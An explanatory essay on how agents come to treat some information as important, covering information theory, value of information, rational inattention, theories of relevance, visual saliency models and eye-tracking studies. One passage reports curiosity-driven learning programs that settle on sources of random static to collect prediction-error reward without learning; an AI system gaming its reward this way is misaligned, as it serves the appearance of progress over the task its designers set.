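# Salience and importance: how agents come to treat some information as mattering more

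## Why an agent cannot treat all inputs alike

An agent is any system that selects actions based on what it takes in from its surroundings, such as an animal, a person, or perhaps a robot or a firm. An agent of any complexity takes in far more than it acts on. Information can stand out by being salient or important. Salience is how strongly something draws on the agent's attention or processing at a given moment. Importance is how much difference something makes to what the agent pursues, needs or cares about, whether or not the agent notices it.

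A walker who is short of water comes to a fork in the path. Down the left branch she can see a bright red jacket, and down the right branch a faint line of green plants that may mark a stream. She notices the jacket first because it is conspicuous. Conspicuity is salience that comes from the stimulus alone: brightness, contrast and sudden onset can draw attention whatever the viewer wants. The plants are important because she needs water, and they would be important even if she never saw them.

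Relevance is narrower. It is the bearing of a piece of information on a particular question or task. The jacket is relevant to whether anyone else is out walking today, but it is unimportant if the walker has no use for the answer. If the person wearing it is carrying a full flask, the jacket becomes important, even though its colour hasn't changed. Concern is a standing disposition to treat something as mattering, and it belongs to the walker rather than to anything she sees. It shows in her attention, emotion and action together. She scans for damp ground, worries as her bottle empties, and would leave the path for a stream.

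Not everyone uses the words this way. Zarcone, van Schijndel and colleagues (2016) reviewed research on language in *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing*. They found that vision researchers mostly use "salience" to mean conspicuity, while linguists use it both for unexpected, incongruous items and for recently mentioned items that are already in mind. Some papers therefore associate salience with low predictability and others with high predictability.

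### What Shannon's measure counts

It would be convenient if importance were just a quantity of information, because an exact theory of that quantity already exists. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, treated a message as one selection from a set of possible messages, and measured information by the uncertainty that the selection removes. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely options. A teletype symbol drawn from 32 equally likely symbols carries five bits, since five halvings single it out. Where the options have unequal probabilities, the average uncertainty is the entropy,

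H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th option. Entropy is zero when the outcome is certain, and it is highest when every outcome is equally likely.

Entropy describes one source taken alone. To say how much one thing reveals about another, Shannon started from the uncertainty about the first and subtracted whatever uncertainty remains for someone who knows the second:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

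Mutual information measures how much a received signal reduces uncertainty about what was sent. Claude Shannon gave the example of a line that carries 1,000 binary digits a second, with noise that flips one digit in a hundred. The line conveys 919 bits of information a second rather than 990, because the receiver does not know which digits are wrong, and that uncertainty amounts to 81 bits a second. If the noise is so heavy that the output is unrelated to the input, half the digits still match by chance, as they would if the receiver tossed a coin for each one, but the mutual information is zero.

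The same formula applies to the walker. Suppose water is equally likely to lie down either branch, so she starts with one bit of uncertainty, and suppose that a line of green plants marks the branch with water nine times in ten. Seeing the plants reduces her uncertainty to about 0.47 bits, so they give her about 0.53 bits of information about where the water is. If people in red jackets turn up on either branch regardless of where the water is, seeing a red jacket gives her no information about it.

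This result depends above all on the choice of water as X, which the formula did not supply. A boundary stone at the fork might show for certain which of two farmers owns the field. That is a full bit of information, nearly twice what the plants provide, but it is no use to her. Mutual information measures relevance only to a question that somebody has already chosen. Shannon explicitly set meaning aside as irrelevant to the engineering problem, and Weaver, in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver’s Introduction*, explained that a message heavy with meaning and a piece of pure nonsense can therefore contain exactly the same amount of information.

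### White noise

An input can carry more information, measured in bits, without being more important. The standard example is static on an untuned television. Every pixel is random and independent of its neighbours, and no frame helps to predict the next, so the entropy is as high as the screen allows, yet nobody wants to watch it. Zarcone and colleagues call this the snow-screen paradox. They take the example from the vision researchers Itti and Baldi, who called static in the long run "the most boring of all television programs". Itti and Baldi proposed measuring how far an observation shifts the observer's beliefs instead of how improbable it was. The first second of static scores high because it leads the viewer to suspect that the set is broken. Later frames are just as unpredictable, but they score low because the viewer already expects static and no longer changes any belief about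 the television.

*Algorithmic Simplicity and Relevance* (Dessalles, 2011) offers a different solution, based on what people find worth telling one another. It defines unexpectedness as one length minus another, both in bits. The first is the length of the shortest set of instructions the world would need to produce a situation, given what the observer believes about how the world works. The second is the length of the shortest description of the situation that the observer can give. A lottery draw of 1–2–3–4–5–6 is as hard to produce as any other draw, about 34 bits for six numbers out of 49, but it can be described in a few bits, so people find it newsworthy. A given burst of white noise is hard to produce and just as hard to describe, so its unexpectedness is zero, which is consistent with people finding it boring.

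The measure can also be negative. For the death last week of a 40-year-old woman in some distant place, Dessalles allows 11 bits to fix the week and 33 bits to pick her out from everyone alive, for a score of −22. If she lived next door, the description would be shorter and the score would be positive. This is a plausible account of gossip but an incomplete account of importance. Dessalles acknowledges that losing a life and losing ten euros are different matters, however unexpected each may be. He adds a separate term for the emotional scale of an event, which his theory of unexpectedness does not supply, and leaves open how the two combine.

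Programmers have met the same difficulty when trying to make learning programs explore. A common method is to reward the program for whatever it fails to predict. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) describes how such a program can find a source of static and stay there, collecting reward for observations that never improve its model of the world. In the experiments of *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), an agent whose reward equaled its raw prediction error failed completely once some cells of its environment were random. Rewarding improvement in prediction helped somewhat, since no agent can get better at predicting noise, but one noisy sample can still look like progress. An agent rewarded for its improvement after each single update ended with a mean error of 2.94, compared with 2.35 for an agent that wandered at random. The paper's proposed method, which counts improvement cumulatively, brought the error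 below 3.0 more than 21,000 steps sooner than the single-update version did. Even this method tracks only whether there is something to learn, so the boundary stone would pass its test.

### Scarce attention

None of this yet shows that an agent has to give some inputs more weight than others. A sufficiently powerful agent could perhaps treat them all equally.

People cannot treat all inputs alike because their senses take in far more information than their behaviour can express. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that the senses gather about a billion bits a second, while behaviour as a whole runs at about ten. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the second figure is the rate at which a person removes uncertainty about the outcome of a given task. In typing, for example, variation in movement counts only if it changes the text. The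 figure therefore covers only information that matters to the task, which someone has to define before measuring.

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports an objection to this figure from Sauerbrei and Pruszynski that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which they say carries most of a person's information throughput. They may well be right about the body as a whole. But the walker at the fork faces a deliberate choice, and there the gap between sensory input and behaviour remains enormous even on cautious figures. The same paper puts the output of the retina alone at around ten million bits a second, a million times the rate of behaviour.

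Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, argued in a 1971 essay on organisations that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" (quoted on the blog Conversable Economist, 2015). He compared this to a world rich in rabbits, which is poor in lettuce, because information consumes the attention of those who receive it. Most of the cost of information therefore falls on the reader, and Simon suggested that friends include their reading time when working out what the New York Times cost them.

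In one of his cases, retold in *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018), a Foreign Office whose teletypes fell behind in busy weeks replaced them with much faster line printers. Apparently no one asked whether the officials, including the minister, could read the extra dispatches. At the same event, the economist Martin Shubik argued that full financial accounts can be a means of swindling small shareholders who do not understand the footnotes. Extra information, even if true, can harm a reader with limited time by displacing what she needs.

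Limited capacity forces an agent to leave out some inputs, but does not by itself determine which ones. An agent that discarded inputs at random would still stay within its limit. The argument from scarcity also would not apply to an agent with unbounded capacity.

### The many-many problem

In *Attention as Selection for Action*, the philosopher Wayne Wu offers an argument that does not depend on scarcity. A person with a football and a basketball in front of them could kick either ball with either leg, but can perform only one of these four actions at a time. To act at all, they must settle on one link between an input and a response. Wu calls this the many-many problem, and it is much larger in ordinary life. Many objects are in view, and each has many properties, not all of which matter to the action (a kick depends on the ball's position but not its colour). The other senses and memory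 supply still more inputs.

Wu points out that the argument holds even for an agent with unlimited processing capacity. A kicker who could compute all four kicks in full detail at once still could not carry them all out, because she has only one body, just as the walker can take only one branch. The argument does require that some of the available actions exclude others. It would not apply to a being that could do everything at once, but it is hard to see in what sense such a being would be choosing.

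Wu also imagines a creature that perceives many things, all equally salient to it. If three objects are in view and a fourth appears, the new one would stand out to a person, but the creature merely represents four objects instead of three. Wu argues that selectivity becomes attention only when it serves action. Making new objects look brighter to the creature would therefore not make it attend to them, any more than you attend to an object by pressing on your eyeball to blur it.

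In *Action always involves attention* (2019), Wu defends the claim that every action involves such a problem against supposed counterexamples from the philosophers Jennings and Nanay. His case rests on the contrast with a pure reflex, in which one stimulus fixes one response and nothing remains to select. *Problems for Selection Problems* (2024) raises a different objection to his later book, *Movements of the Mind*. It argues that prior causes necessitate some intentional actions, so those actions cannot be choices among causally possible alternatives. That may be a serious objection to a general theory of action, but it matters little here, because inputs can differ in their influence on an action whether or not prior causes necessitate it. Even if the state of the walker's brain made her right turn inevitable, some of her inputs contributed to it, and she would have turned the same way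 without others.

The argument shows that inputs must differ in their effect on what the agent does, but not that they must differ in how much processing they get. An agent with capacity to spare might examine everything with equal care before it decides. The argument also doesn't guarantee a good selection, since tossing a coin between the two balls would solve the problem too. Wu addresses this by requiring that, in intentional action, the selection fit the agent's intentions and be partly caused by them. For example, a person selects the hammer because she means to drive in a nail.

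Learning can make important features salient, so that attention goes to them almost automatically. In *Movements of Mind. Post 2*, a blog post about the book, Wu describes recordings of where people look when they search the same X-ray for anomalies. Viewers without medical training fixate on features that stand out but mean nothing medically, while the expert radiologist's gaze goes straight to the anomaly.

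### Important to whom

An electron in an electromagnetic field treats all its inputs alike. In *Cognitive Development of the Web*, Veitas and Weinbaum (2014) note that every difference in the field affects the electron and determines its response, so it selects neither what to respond to nor how. They do not count it as a cognitive agent, but they count a thermostat as a rudimentary one because its response to a change in temperature also depends on its own current state. On their account, an event acquires meaning for an agent when the agent's selection relates it to a context, which includes the agent's goals.

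The thermostat example makes it easier than the walker example to distinguish the weight a system gives to information from whether that information matters to the system. A thermostat gives great weight to temperature and none to the colour of the wallpaper, but a reading of 15 degrees may matter only to the householder, who is cold. Observers also bring their own interests to the fork in the walker's path. To a rescuer searching for a lost hiker in a red jacket, the jacket is the most important thing in the landscape.

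There are two questions to answer. The first is how an agent computes its weights, or how a designer could compute them for it. The second is what makes something important to the agent itself, and not just to an observer or its designer. A method can answer the first question very well without addressing the second.

On a simple definition, information is important to an agent if it bears on one of the agent's goals, where a goal is any state that the agent's behaviour works to bring about or keep, whatever the origin of that behaviour. Static bears on none of the viewer's goals and the boundary stone on none of the walker's, but the plants bear on her goal of getting water, whether she sees them or not. Ranking information by importance also requires a measure of how much it bears on a goal, which is called the value of information. The agent must also find the inputs that bear on its goals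 without first checking all those that do not, which is the frame problem. Finally, the thermostat has a goal by this definition, so anyone who doubts that 15 degrees matters to it will want a further condition, perhaps that the agent cares.

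## Importance worked out from a given goal

Once someone has assigned numbers to an agent's possible gains and losses, the importance of a piece of information can be calculated. Suppose that reaching water is worth 10 to the walker, a dry path is worth 0, and the water is equally likely to lie down either branch. If she picks a branch now, she can expect 5 on average. If she first climbs a bank from which she can see the stream, she will always pick correctly and get 10. The view from the bank is therefore worth 5 to her, and she should climb if the effort would take away less than that.

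This difference is the value of information: the expected payoff of choosing after a signal, minus the expected payoff of choosing without it. In symbols,

V = Σₛ p(s) maxₐ E[U(a,w) | s] − maxₐ E[U(a,w)]

where s is a signal the agent might receive, a is an action, w is the state of the world, and U(a,w) is the payoff of that action in that state. E stands for an average over the possible states, weighted by how probable the agent takes each to be. Before the minus sign, the agent picks the best action separately for each signal. After it, she has to settle on one action without any signal. Decision analysts usually cite a 1966 paper by Ronald Howard for this idea, but Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, traces it to a neglected 1931 article by the Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson.

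Most signals are less reliable than a clear view. If a signal is right 80% of the time, the walker follows it and expects 8, so the signal is worth 3. It carries about 0.28 bits of information about the water. The green plants, which are right 90% of the time and carry 0.53 bits, are worth 4. Value rises evenly with accuracy, but information does not. The first 0.28 bits are worth 3, while the remaining 0.72 bits, which would take the walker from 80% accuracy to certainty, add only 2.

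Learning which of two sisters owns the red jacket would give the walker one bit of information, but like the bit from the boundary stone, it is worth 0 because she would take the same branch either way.

Even information about the water can be worth nothing. Suppose the walker is already 90% sure that the water is on the left. A signal that is correct 80% of the time carries about 0.1 bits about where the water is. But if the signal points right, her confidence in the left branch only falls to 69%, so she goes left anyway. In *Utility, informativity and protocols*, Van Rooy generalizes this by valuing a question at the average gain from its possible answers, which is zero only if no answer would change what the asker does.

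Van Rooy also considers scoring a single answer by comparing the agent's prospects after hearing it with her prospects before. On this measure, a signal pointing left scores 0.73 for the walker, because it strengthens a choice she had already made, and a signal pointing right scores −2.08. The two scores, weighted by how often each signal occurs, again average zero, so the value of asking is the same. This measure is probably closer to how people speak of important news. A thirsty person would call it important that her path may be dry, even if she has no better path.

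Shannon's measure of information, in bits, also measures its value to one kind of agent, whose only goal is to have accurate beliefs about one chosen question. Van Rooy takes an example from the statistician José Bernardo, in which a client pays a weather forecaster according to the logarithm of the probability she gave to the weather that actually occurs. She does best by reporting her honest probabilities, and the value of any signal to her is proportional to its mutual information with the weather.

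### When more information hurts

Hosiasson proved that an agent never lowers her expected payoff by taking free information before she decides, because she can always ignore it and do what she would have done without it. The information often raises her expected payoff.

The theorem depends on assumptions about the agent. Pettigrew explains that the result can change under theories of rational choice that give special weight to risk. Eichberger and Pasichnichenko (2025) find that information can have negative value for an agent who lacks well-specified probabilities, depending on her attitude to ambiguity. An agent can also misread the evidence. In a simulation in Salge and Polani's *Don't Believe Everything You Hear* (2014), agents searched ten locations for a treasure that occasionally moved. An agent working alone looked in the right place on 18% of its turns. When all the agents watched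 one another and treated each move they saw as independent evidence, they ended up searching the same place, and their success rate fell to 10%, no better than chance. They did better when they discarded some of their observations at random.

The theorem also covers only information that costs nothing, and for an agent with limited attention no information is free.

### How much an agent can ignore

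The calculation can also run in the other direction, from a payoff to the least information that will secure it. Polani, Nehaniv and colleagues, in *Relevant Information in Optimized Persistence vs. Progeny Strategies*, call this amount relevant information. They contrast it with Howard's measure, whose units are those of the payoff and so differ from one problem to the next, whereas relevant information is always in bits. Salge and Polani define it as

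RI(u) = min I(A;W), over all strategies with an average payoff of at least u

where A is the agent's action, W is the state of the world, and a strategy gives the probability of each action in each state. The mutual information between action and world measures how closely the agent's behaviour has to follow the facts. The walker can get an average payoff of 5 with no information at all, by always going left. She needs 0.28 bits for an average of 8 and one full bit for 10. Anything beyond that she can ignore without loss, including every detail of the landscape that would not change which way she goes.

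Polani and colleagues use a quiz show to explain why an agent should sometimes accept less than the best outcome. A contestant chooses between two doors, one hiding 100,000 units and the other nothing, and needs one bit of information to be sure of the prize. If the second door instead hides 99,999 units, the contestant still needs one bit to be sure of the larger prize, but the extra unit is hardly worth the trouble. A contestant content with 99,999 units can pick either door and needs no information.

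An agent can sometimes manage with much less information if it accepts a slightly lower chance of success. In a simulation by the same researchers, a colony of cells can reproduce only if it reaches a critical size. At each step the colony stakes some of its cells on growth, and these either double in number or die, while the rest gradually waste away. The best stake depends on the colony's exact size. In one version, the best strategy required 4.84 bits of information about that size, and the colony succeeded about 28% of the time. A rougher strategy required only 1.73 bits, and the colony succeeded about 27% of the time.

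An agent can even ignore details of its own goal. In *What do You Want to do Today?*, Van Dijk, Polani and Nehaniv (2010) studied an agent that had to reach a given spot in a six-room building. An agent heading for another room needs to know which doorway to take, but it doesn't need to know the exact spot until it gets there. The agent achieved close to 90% of the maximum payoff with half of the goal information that the best strategy required.

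Economists reach similar results by putting a price on attention. Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, proposed that people's actions can depend on what they observe only through a channel of limited capacity, in Shannon's sense. A common version of the theory, which Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, review, replaces the fixed limit with a price. The agent chooses how her actions will depend on the world so as to maximise

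E[U(a,w)] − λ I(A;W)

where λ is the price of one bit. Suppose a bit costs the walker 5. Complete certainty about the water would gain her 5 and cost her 5, so she might as well guess. A signal that is right 80% of the time gains her 3 and costs about 1.39, and no other level of accuracy leaves her better off. If the price doubles, the best accuracy falls to 67%. And if she is already more than 80% sure of one branch, then at a price of 5 per bit she should pay for nothing and simply take it.

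Maćkowiak and colleagues give a less innocent example of the same behaviour. An employer who expects little of applicants from a certain group may find it optimal to reject them without reading their applications. Reading an application might change the decision, but the employer expects that, on average, the benefit would not justify the effort. Information that is not worth an agent's attention, given its own goal, may be extremely important to someone else.

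The theory also predicts which differences an agent will ignore and which she will examine closely. If a commuter is equally likely to take the train or a red bus, and a blue bus is added on the same route, she has no reason to distinguish between the buses. She still takes the train half the time and splits the other half between the buses. Someone whose bank charges heavily for overdrafts will read her balance more closely when it is negative, because a mistake there costs her more.

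The weakest part of the theory is its assumption that every bit of information takes the same effort to acquire. In experiments that Maćkowiak and colleagues describe, people found it much harder to tell 49 balls from 51 than 10 from 90. If the two possibilities are equally likely, the answer provides one bit in both cases, so the effort should be the same. Maćkowiak and colleagues regard measuring effort in bits as a reasonable benchmark when people can get information in whatever form suits them, for instance by asking someone who knows.

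Another question is how an agent with limited attention could work out the best way to use it. Maćkowiak and colleagues reply that people behave as if they had worked this out, mainly in decisions they make repeatedly. A manager who reads hundreds of CVs a day knows where to look, but a driver who sees the car in front burst a tyre and spin out of control probably does not. This is a fair defence of the theory as a description of habits, but it leaves out the effort of deciding what to evaluate.

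### Questions instead of payoffs

People also want to know things that don't help with any decision they could name. Floridi's *Understanding Epistemic Relevance* therefore starts from the questions an agent asks. In the simplest version of his account, information is relevant to someone if it answers a question she asks. "The train to London leaves at 13.15" is relevant to Mary if she has asked when her train leaves.

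Floridi finds this too crude, because it has no degrees and makes everything an agent has not asked about irrelevant. He adds degrees by multiplying the probability that she asks the question by the probability that the information answers it adequately. But a perfect answer to a question she is unlikely to ask then scores close to zero, even if she would badly want to know it. For example, if Mary has lost her job and nobody has told her, she isn't asking about it because she has no idea there is anything to ask.

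One remedy would be to consider what Mary would ask if she had the information. As Floridi points out, this runs into a puzzle from Plato's *Meno*: if she already had the answer, she would have no need to ask. His solution is to imagine that she knows only that there may be some news on the subject, as if she were holding a sealed envelope. In his final version, the relevance of a piece of information is

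P(she would ask, if told there might be news) × P(the information answers her adequately)

and if she does in fact ask, the first factor is 1. Mary would certainly open an envelope about her job. A friend who knew and kept quiet could not excuse himself by saying that she never asked.

This account differs from the payoff-based ones in the case of the sisters and the jacket. If the walker is curious about whose jacket it is, the answer is relevant to her, even though it doesn't affect which path she takes. A decision theorist could get the same result only by adding the satisfaction of curiosity to the walker's payoffs.

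The accounts also treat falsehood differently. For Floridi, a false answer is not relevant. If the train leaves at 13.15, being told 14.25 is merely a nuisance. He allows that a falsehood can be relevant indirectly, as a pupil's wrong answer is to someone assessing the pupil. The value of information, by contrast, depends only on how signals correlate with facts. A signpost that always points to the dry path is worth 5 to a walker who knows this, as much as a truthful one.

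Floridi's formula measures relevance, as he intended, but does not measure the stakes. Mary would surely ask both about her job and whether her train had changed platforms. An adequate answer to either question scores 1, though losing her job matters far more than a platform change. The formula therefore cannot rank information by importance without something like payoffs.

Floridi's account of relevance also applies only to agents that can ask questions. Critics object that the location of food is surely relevant to an amoeba. He replies that the food is vitally important to it as a physical fact, but that nothing can be relevant to an amoeba in his sense. He adds that one could treat a sunflower's response to light as a question that evolution has built into it, and he cites the work of Polani and colleagues as a way to measure relevance in such cases. That measure reintroduces payoffs,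 which also enter his main account because he defines a rational agent as one that has preferences among outcomes and acts to maximize expected utility.

### Who supplies the goal

All these methods need a list of possibilities to start from. Pettigrew's framework begins with a set of possible worlds and a set of options, with a payoff for each option in each world. If there is a spring a hundred metres behind the walker and she has never considered turning back, her calculation assigns no value, not even a low one, to a sign of the spring, because it doesn't include that possibility. A contributor to the online discussion *Value of information* makes the same point about choosing a career, where working out the options is probably harder than picking one.

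These methods also need a goal. Van Dijk and colleagues say they leave aside where it comes from: it may be a master's command to a dog, or a hungry predator's own decision to chase a particular animal. Rakow (2023), in *Framing Relevance for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, applies a similar approach to self-driving cars. A car approaching a crossing has to brake for pedestrians regardless of their number or the colour of their shirts. Their number becomes relevant if the car also aims to keep the journey short, since a large group takes longer to cross and a detour might be quicker. In this framework, the designers supply both the goals and the model of the world.

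Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, object that a goal supplied in this way shows only what information means to the scientist who assigned it, not what it means to the system itself. The formula for the value of information would work just as well if an observer treated the walker as a land surveyor and gave her a payoff of 10 for identifying the owner of the field. The boundary stone would then be worth 5 and the plants nothing. Kolchinsky and Wolpert would replace the assigned goal with the system's own survival.

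A decision theorist could reasonably reply that nobody has to assign the walker a goal, because an observer can infer her preferences from her choices. If she will climb the bank when the climb lowers her payoff by 4 but not when it lowers it by 6, the view is worth about 5 to her. If she walks past the boundary stone without a glance, she doesn't have a surveyor's goal. As long as her choices are consistent enough, the observer can find a set of payoffs that fits them, and whether it fits depends on her choices, not on what the observer would like.

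A single choice reveals little about how much something matters. A mildly thirsty walker and a desperate one would both follow the green plants. To tell them apart, the observer has to see what else each would give up for water, which takes more observations but is possible in principle. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* similarly distinguishes the gain in expected utility from the most one should pay for a piece of information, and advises against relying on the gain when attitudes to risk matter.

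Inattention makes it harder to infer preferences from choices. If the walker passes within sight of a stream and does not stop, an observer cannot tell from her choice alone whether she did not want water or did not notice the stream. An observer who assumes that she noticed it can get her preferences wrong. Maćkowiak and colleagues point out that a rationally inattentive person can even appear to have inconsistent preferences, choosing A over B, B over C and C over A, because each set of options leads her to attend to different things. Several economists have worked out what patterns of choice to expect from people who allocate their attention optimally, so choices can still be informative. But the observer then needs a theory of what the agent attends to in order to infer what she wants, although the plan was to explain her attention by what she wants.

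Another problem with the reply is that it also applies to a thermostat. A thermostat behaves consistently, so an observer could infer a preference for warmth from its switching and calculate what a more accurate thermometer would be worth to it. Anyone who doubts that the temperature matters to the thermostat therefore needs more than consistent choice to show that anything matters to the walker.

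Floridi considers defending his own account in a similar way, by saying that information is relevant to an agent if the agent behaves as though it were. He compares this to testing for acid with litmus paper, which shows whether a liquid is acid but explains nothing without a theory of what acids are. The walker's choices are likewise good evidence that water matters to her, but they do not explain why it does, or show whether anything matters to the thermostat.

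## How the brain ranks what the senses deliver

An agent has to identify signals before it can calculate what they are worth. The walker at the fork has many things in view but can look directly at only one at a time. Her brain therefore has to rank the places in the scene before she knows what most of them contain, and part of that ranking doesn't require a goal.

*A Model of Saliency-Based Visual Attention for Rapid Scene Analysis* (Itti, Koch and Niebur, 1998) describes a program that ranks places in a picture using only the picture itself. It produces a saliency map, which gives each place a number for its conspicuity, or how much it stands out from its surroundings.

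The program starts with a colour photograph and makes eight smaller copies, each blurrier than the last. It then subtracts a blurry copy from a sharper one, point by point. The difference is large only where a small area is unlike the wider area around it. Many neurons in the visual system respond in a similar way, because a stimulus in the centre of a neuron's patch of the visual field excites it and one in the surrounding ring inhibits it. The program repeats the subtraction at six pairs of scales for each of seven features: brightness, two colour contrasts (red against green and blue against yellow) and edges at four angles. This produces 42 feature maps.

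If the program just added these maps together, clutter that appears in many of them could hide an object that stands out in only one. It therefore rescales each map so that the highest peak has a fixed value M, finds the average m of the other peaks, and multiplies the whole map by (M − m)². Suppose M is 10. If the red jacket is the one strong peak in a red–green map and the other peaks average 2, the program multiplies that map by 64. If stones and branches produce edges of similar strength everywhere, so that the other peaks average 9, it multiplies the edge map by 1. It then combines the maps into one for brightness, one for colour and one for orientation, applies the same steps to those three, and averages them.

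The jacket produces the highest peak. In one of the photographs that Itti and colleagues used, an orange telephone box does so for the same reason. The program directs attention to the highest peak, then suppresses that location for 500 to 900 milliseconds of simulated time, because attention would otherwise stay there. Attention then moves to the next highest peak, and so on. A faint line of plants on a green and brown hillside would rank low even if the walker were very thirsty, because nothing in the calculation represents water or thirst.

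The program reproduces some well-known facts about human search. It finds a single red bar among green ones immediately, no matter how many green ones there are. If the target is the only red horizontal bar among red vertical and green horizontal ones, its search time grows steadily with the number of bars, as a person's does. But an object can stand out only in a feature for which the program has a map. This version had no map for motion, so waving would not make a person on the hillside stand out.

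### Where people look

Researchers can test a saliency map by measuring how often it gives a higher value to a place where a viewer looked than to a comparison place. Guessing would score 0.5. *Eye guidance in natural vision* (Tatler, Hayhoe and colleagues, 2011) reports scores of about 0.55 to 0.65 for people looking at pictures of complex scenes. General habits of eye movement, such as a preference for short and horizontal jumps, predicted gaze better than salience did. People look at objects, and objects tend to have edges and colours that differ from the background, so a saliency map could score above 0.5 even if contrast itself did not attract the eye.

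The scores can fall to chance when viewers have a task. In one experiment that Tatler and colleagues describe, people moved through a virtual environment, avoiding some objects and deliberately bumping into others. Only 15% of their fixations (pauses in which the eye rests on one spot) fell on the background, whereas a saliency model predicted more than 70%.

The Russian psychologist Alfred Yarbus had already shown how much the task matters by asking people different questions about the same painting, Ilya Repin's *Unexpected Visitor*. As *The intersection between the oculomotor and hippocampal memory systems* recounts, viewers asked to judge the family's wealth looked at the furnishings and wall hangings, while viewers asked to give the people's ages looked at their faces. The painting's saliency map was the same in both cases. Fačevicová, Vymazal and Popelka (2026), in *Advancing eye movement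 analysis through compositional modeling*, repeated the experiment with 144 people and seven tasks. They could identify a viewer's task more often than chance from how the viewer divided their time among parts of the painting.

In *The roles of vision and eye movements in the control of activities* (1999), Land, Mennie and Rusted used a portable eye tracker to record where people looked while making tea. Hayhoe and Ballard review this line of work in *Eye movements in natural behavior* and find that people making tea or sandwiches look at almost nothing irrelevant to the task. They pick up each piece of information just when they need it, such as when they watch the tip of the spout while pouring. They also look at an empty patch of counter before putting something down there. Tatler and colleagues point out that no model based on the image could predict this, since nothing visible distinguishes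 that patch from the rest of the counter.

The task also affects what people take in from the place they are looking at. In an experiment that Hayhoe and Ballard describe, people moved virtual bricks onto conveyor belts, and a brick sometimes changed size on the way. People who did not need to know the size rarely noticed, and sometimes missed the change even while looking straight at the brick. People noticed more often when they had to sort the bricks by size at the end than when size mattered only at pickup.

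Hayhoe and Ballard also describe a simulation of how several tasks could share one pair of eyes. While the simulated person looks away from a task, uncertainty about it grows, and so does the expected loss from a mistake. Gaze then goes to the task with the largest expected loss. This is close to a value-of-information calculation, and it is manageable because it compares a handful of current tasks instead of everything in view.

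Kitchen studies probably make the task-based account look stronger than it is. Making tea has a known sequence of steps, so a researcher can easily tell what a glance was for, sometimes in hindsight. People told only to look at a picture have purposes too, but nobody else knows what they are. Tatler and colleagues therefore reject the common assumption that "free viewing" shows what vision does without a task.

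### Meaning maps

People might also look at part of a scene because it contains something meaningful. *Meaning and Attentional Guidance in Scenes* (Henderson, Hayes and colleagues, 2019) reviews a way to measure how meaningful each part is. Researchers cut a photograph into many overlapping circular patches and show them to people who do not know what scene they come from. These people rate how informative or recognisable each patch is, and the researchers combine the ratings into a "meaning map" of the whole picture.

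In a series of studies, meaning maps predicted gaze better than simple saliency maps. *Center Bias Does Not Account for the Advantage of Meaning Over Salience* reports that this advantage remained in an experiment designed to reduce viewers' tendency to look at the middle of a picture. That tendency could otherwise have explained the advantage, because photographers put interesting things in the middle.

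Pedziwiatr, Kümmerer and colleagues objected in 2021 that meaning maps did no better than the best saliency model available and missed the effect of changes in meaning. An object that does not belong in a scene, such as a kettle in a bath, changes where people look, but raters who see only the patch containing the kettle cannot tell that it is out of place. According to *Semantic object-scene inconsistencies affect eye movements*, maps that do take context into account also failed to predict how such objects affect gaze. Henderson, Hayes and colleagues (2021), in *Meaning maps capture the density of local semantic features in scenes*, defended the method under a narrower description. Such a map shows how much there is to recognise in each patch, but not what the scene means to a viewer.

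The comparison with the best saliency model is also less clear than it sounds, because such models are now neural networks, and some of them learn from records of where people looked. *Deep saliency models learn low-, mid-, and high-level features* examined three and found that their predictions were associated mainly with high-level meaning and low-level salience. A network trained on human gaze can learn to use anything that attracts gaze, so its success is not evidence that conspicuity alone guides where people look.

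Even these networks predict where people look better in some tasks than in others. In *Task-dependence in scene perception*, one of them, DeepGaze2, beat a uniform guess by about 0.7 bits per fixation when people were guessing which country a photograph showed, but by only about 0.4 bits when they were counting people. That means it typically gave the places people looked about 1.6 times the probability that a uniform guess would in the first task, and 1.3 times in the second.

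*Eye movements during free viewing to maximize scene understanding* suggests that people who look at a scene without an assigned task may still be trying to understand it. The paper measures an object's importance by how much erasing the object changes descriptions of the scene. Low-level saliency, meaning maps and DeepGaze all underestimated how often viewers looked at the objects most critical to understanding what was going on. If so, even in free viewing, an object's weight depends on how much it helps the viewer understand the scene.

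### A colour that used to pay

Conspicuity and the current task do not fully explain what draws attention. Anderson, Laurent and Yantis (2011), in *Value-driven attentional capture*, trained 26 people to search for a red or green target among shapes of other colours and report whether a bar inside it was vertical or horizontal. For half of the participants, a correct answer paid five cents 80% of the time when the target was red and 20% of the time when it was green, and one cent otherwise. The colours were reversed for the other half. The better colour was worth an average of 4.2 cents per correct answer and the worse one 1.8, a difference participants had to discover over 1,008 trials.

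The payments then stopped. For another 480 trials, participants searched for the one odd shape among six shapes of different colours. The experimenters told them to ignore colour. The target was never red or green, but on half the trials one of the other shapes was red or green. People took an average of 665 milliseconds to respond when neither colour was present, 673 when the display contained the colour that had paid less, and 681 when it contained the colour that had paid more.

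Sixteen milliseconds is a small delay, but neither of the usual explanations predicts any delay. Red and green did not slow down a separate group with no training, which confirmed that the coloured shape was no more conspicuous than its neighbours. Looking at it could not help with the task either. Participants were still giving weight to the colour after the goal that made it matter no longer applied. In a shorter version of the experiment, with only 240 training trials, the better-paid colour still slowed participants by 16 milliseconds when they came back 4 to 21 days later.

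The money may not have caused this delay. *Reward can modulate attentional capture, independent of top-down set* sets out the objection that participants had also spent the training repeatedly picking out those colours, and might have kept doing so from habit. Anderson and colleagues had tested this by giving ten people the same training for a flat fee. Those people showed no delay, but ten is a small group. Participants who were paid by the trial may also have learned to prioritise the better-paying colour, and that priority may have persisted. This would change the account of how the weight arose, but the weight would still be left over from an earlier goal.

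Such weights do not always last. In *Learned Value Magnifies Salience-Based Attentional Capture*, also from 2011, the same researchers used distractors that were already conspicuous. Distractors previously linked to a large reward slowed people more than equally conspicuous ones linked to a smaller reward, but this difference faded over several hundred trials. But Anderson (2024), in *Trichotomy revisited*, cites evidence that a learned bias can persist for months.

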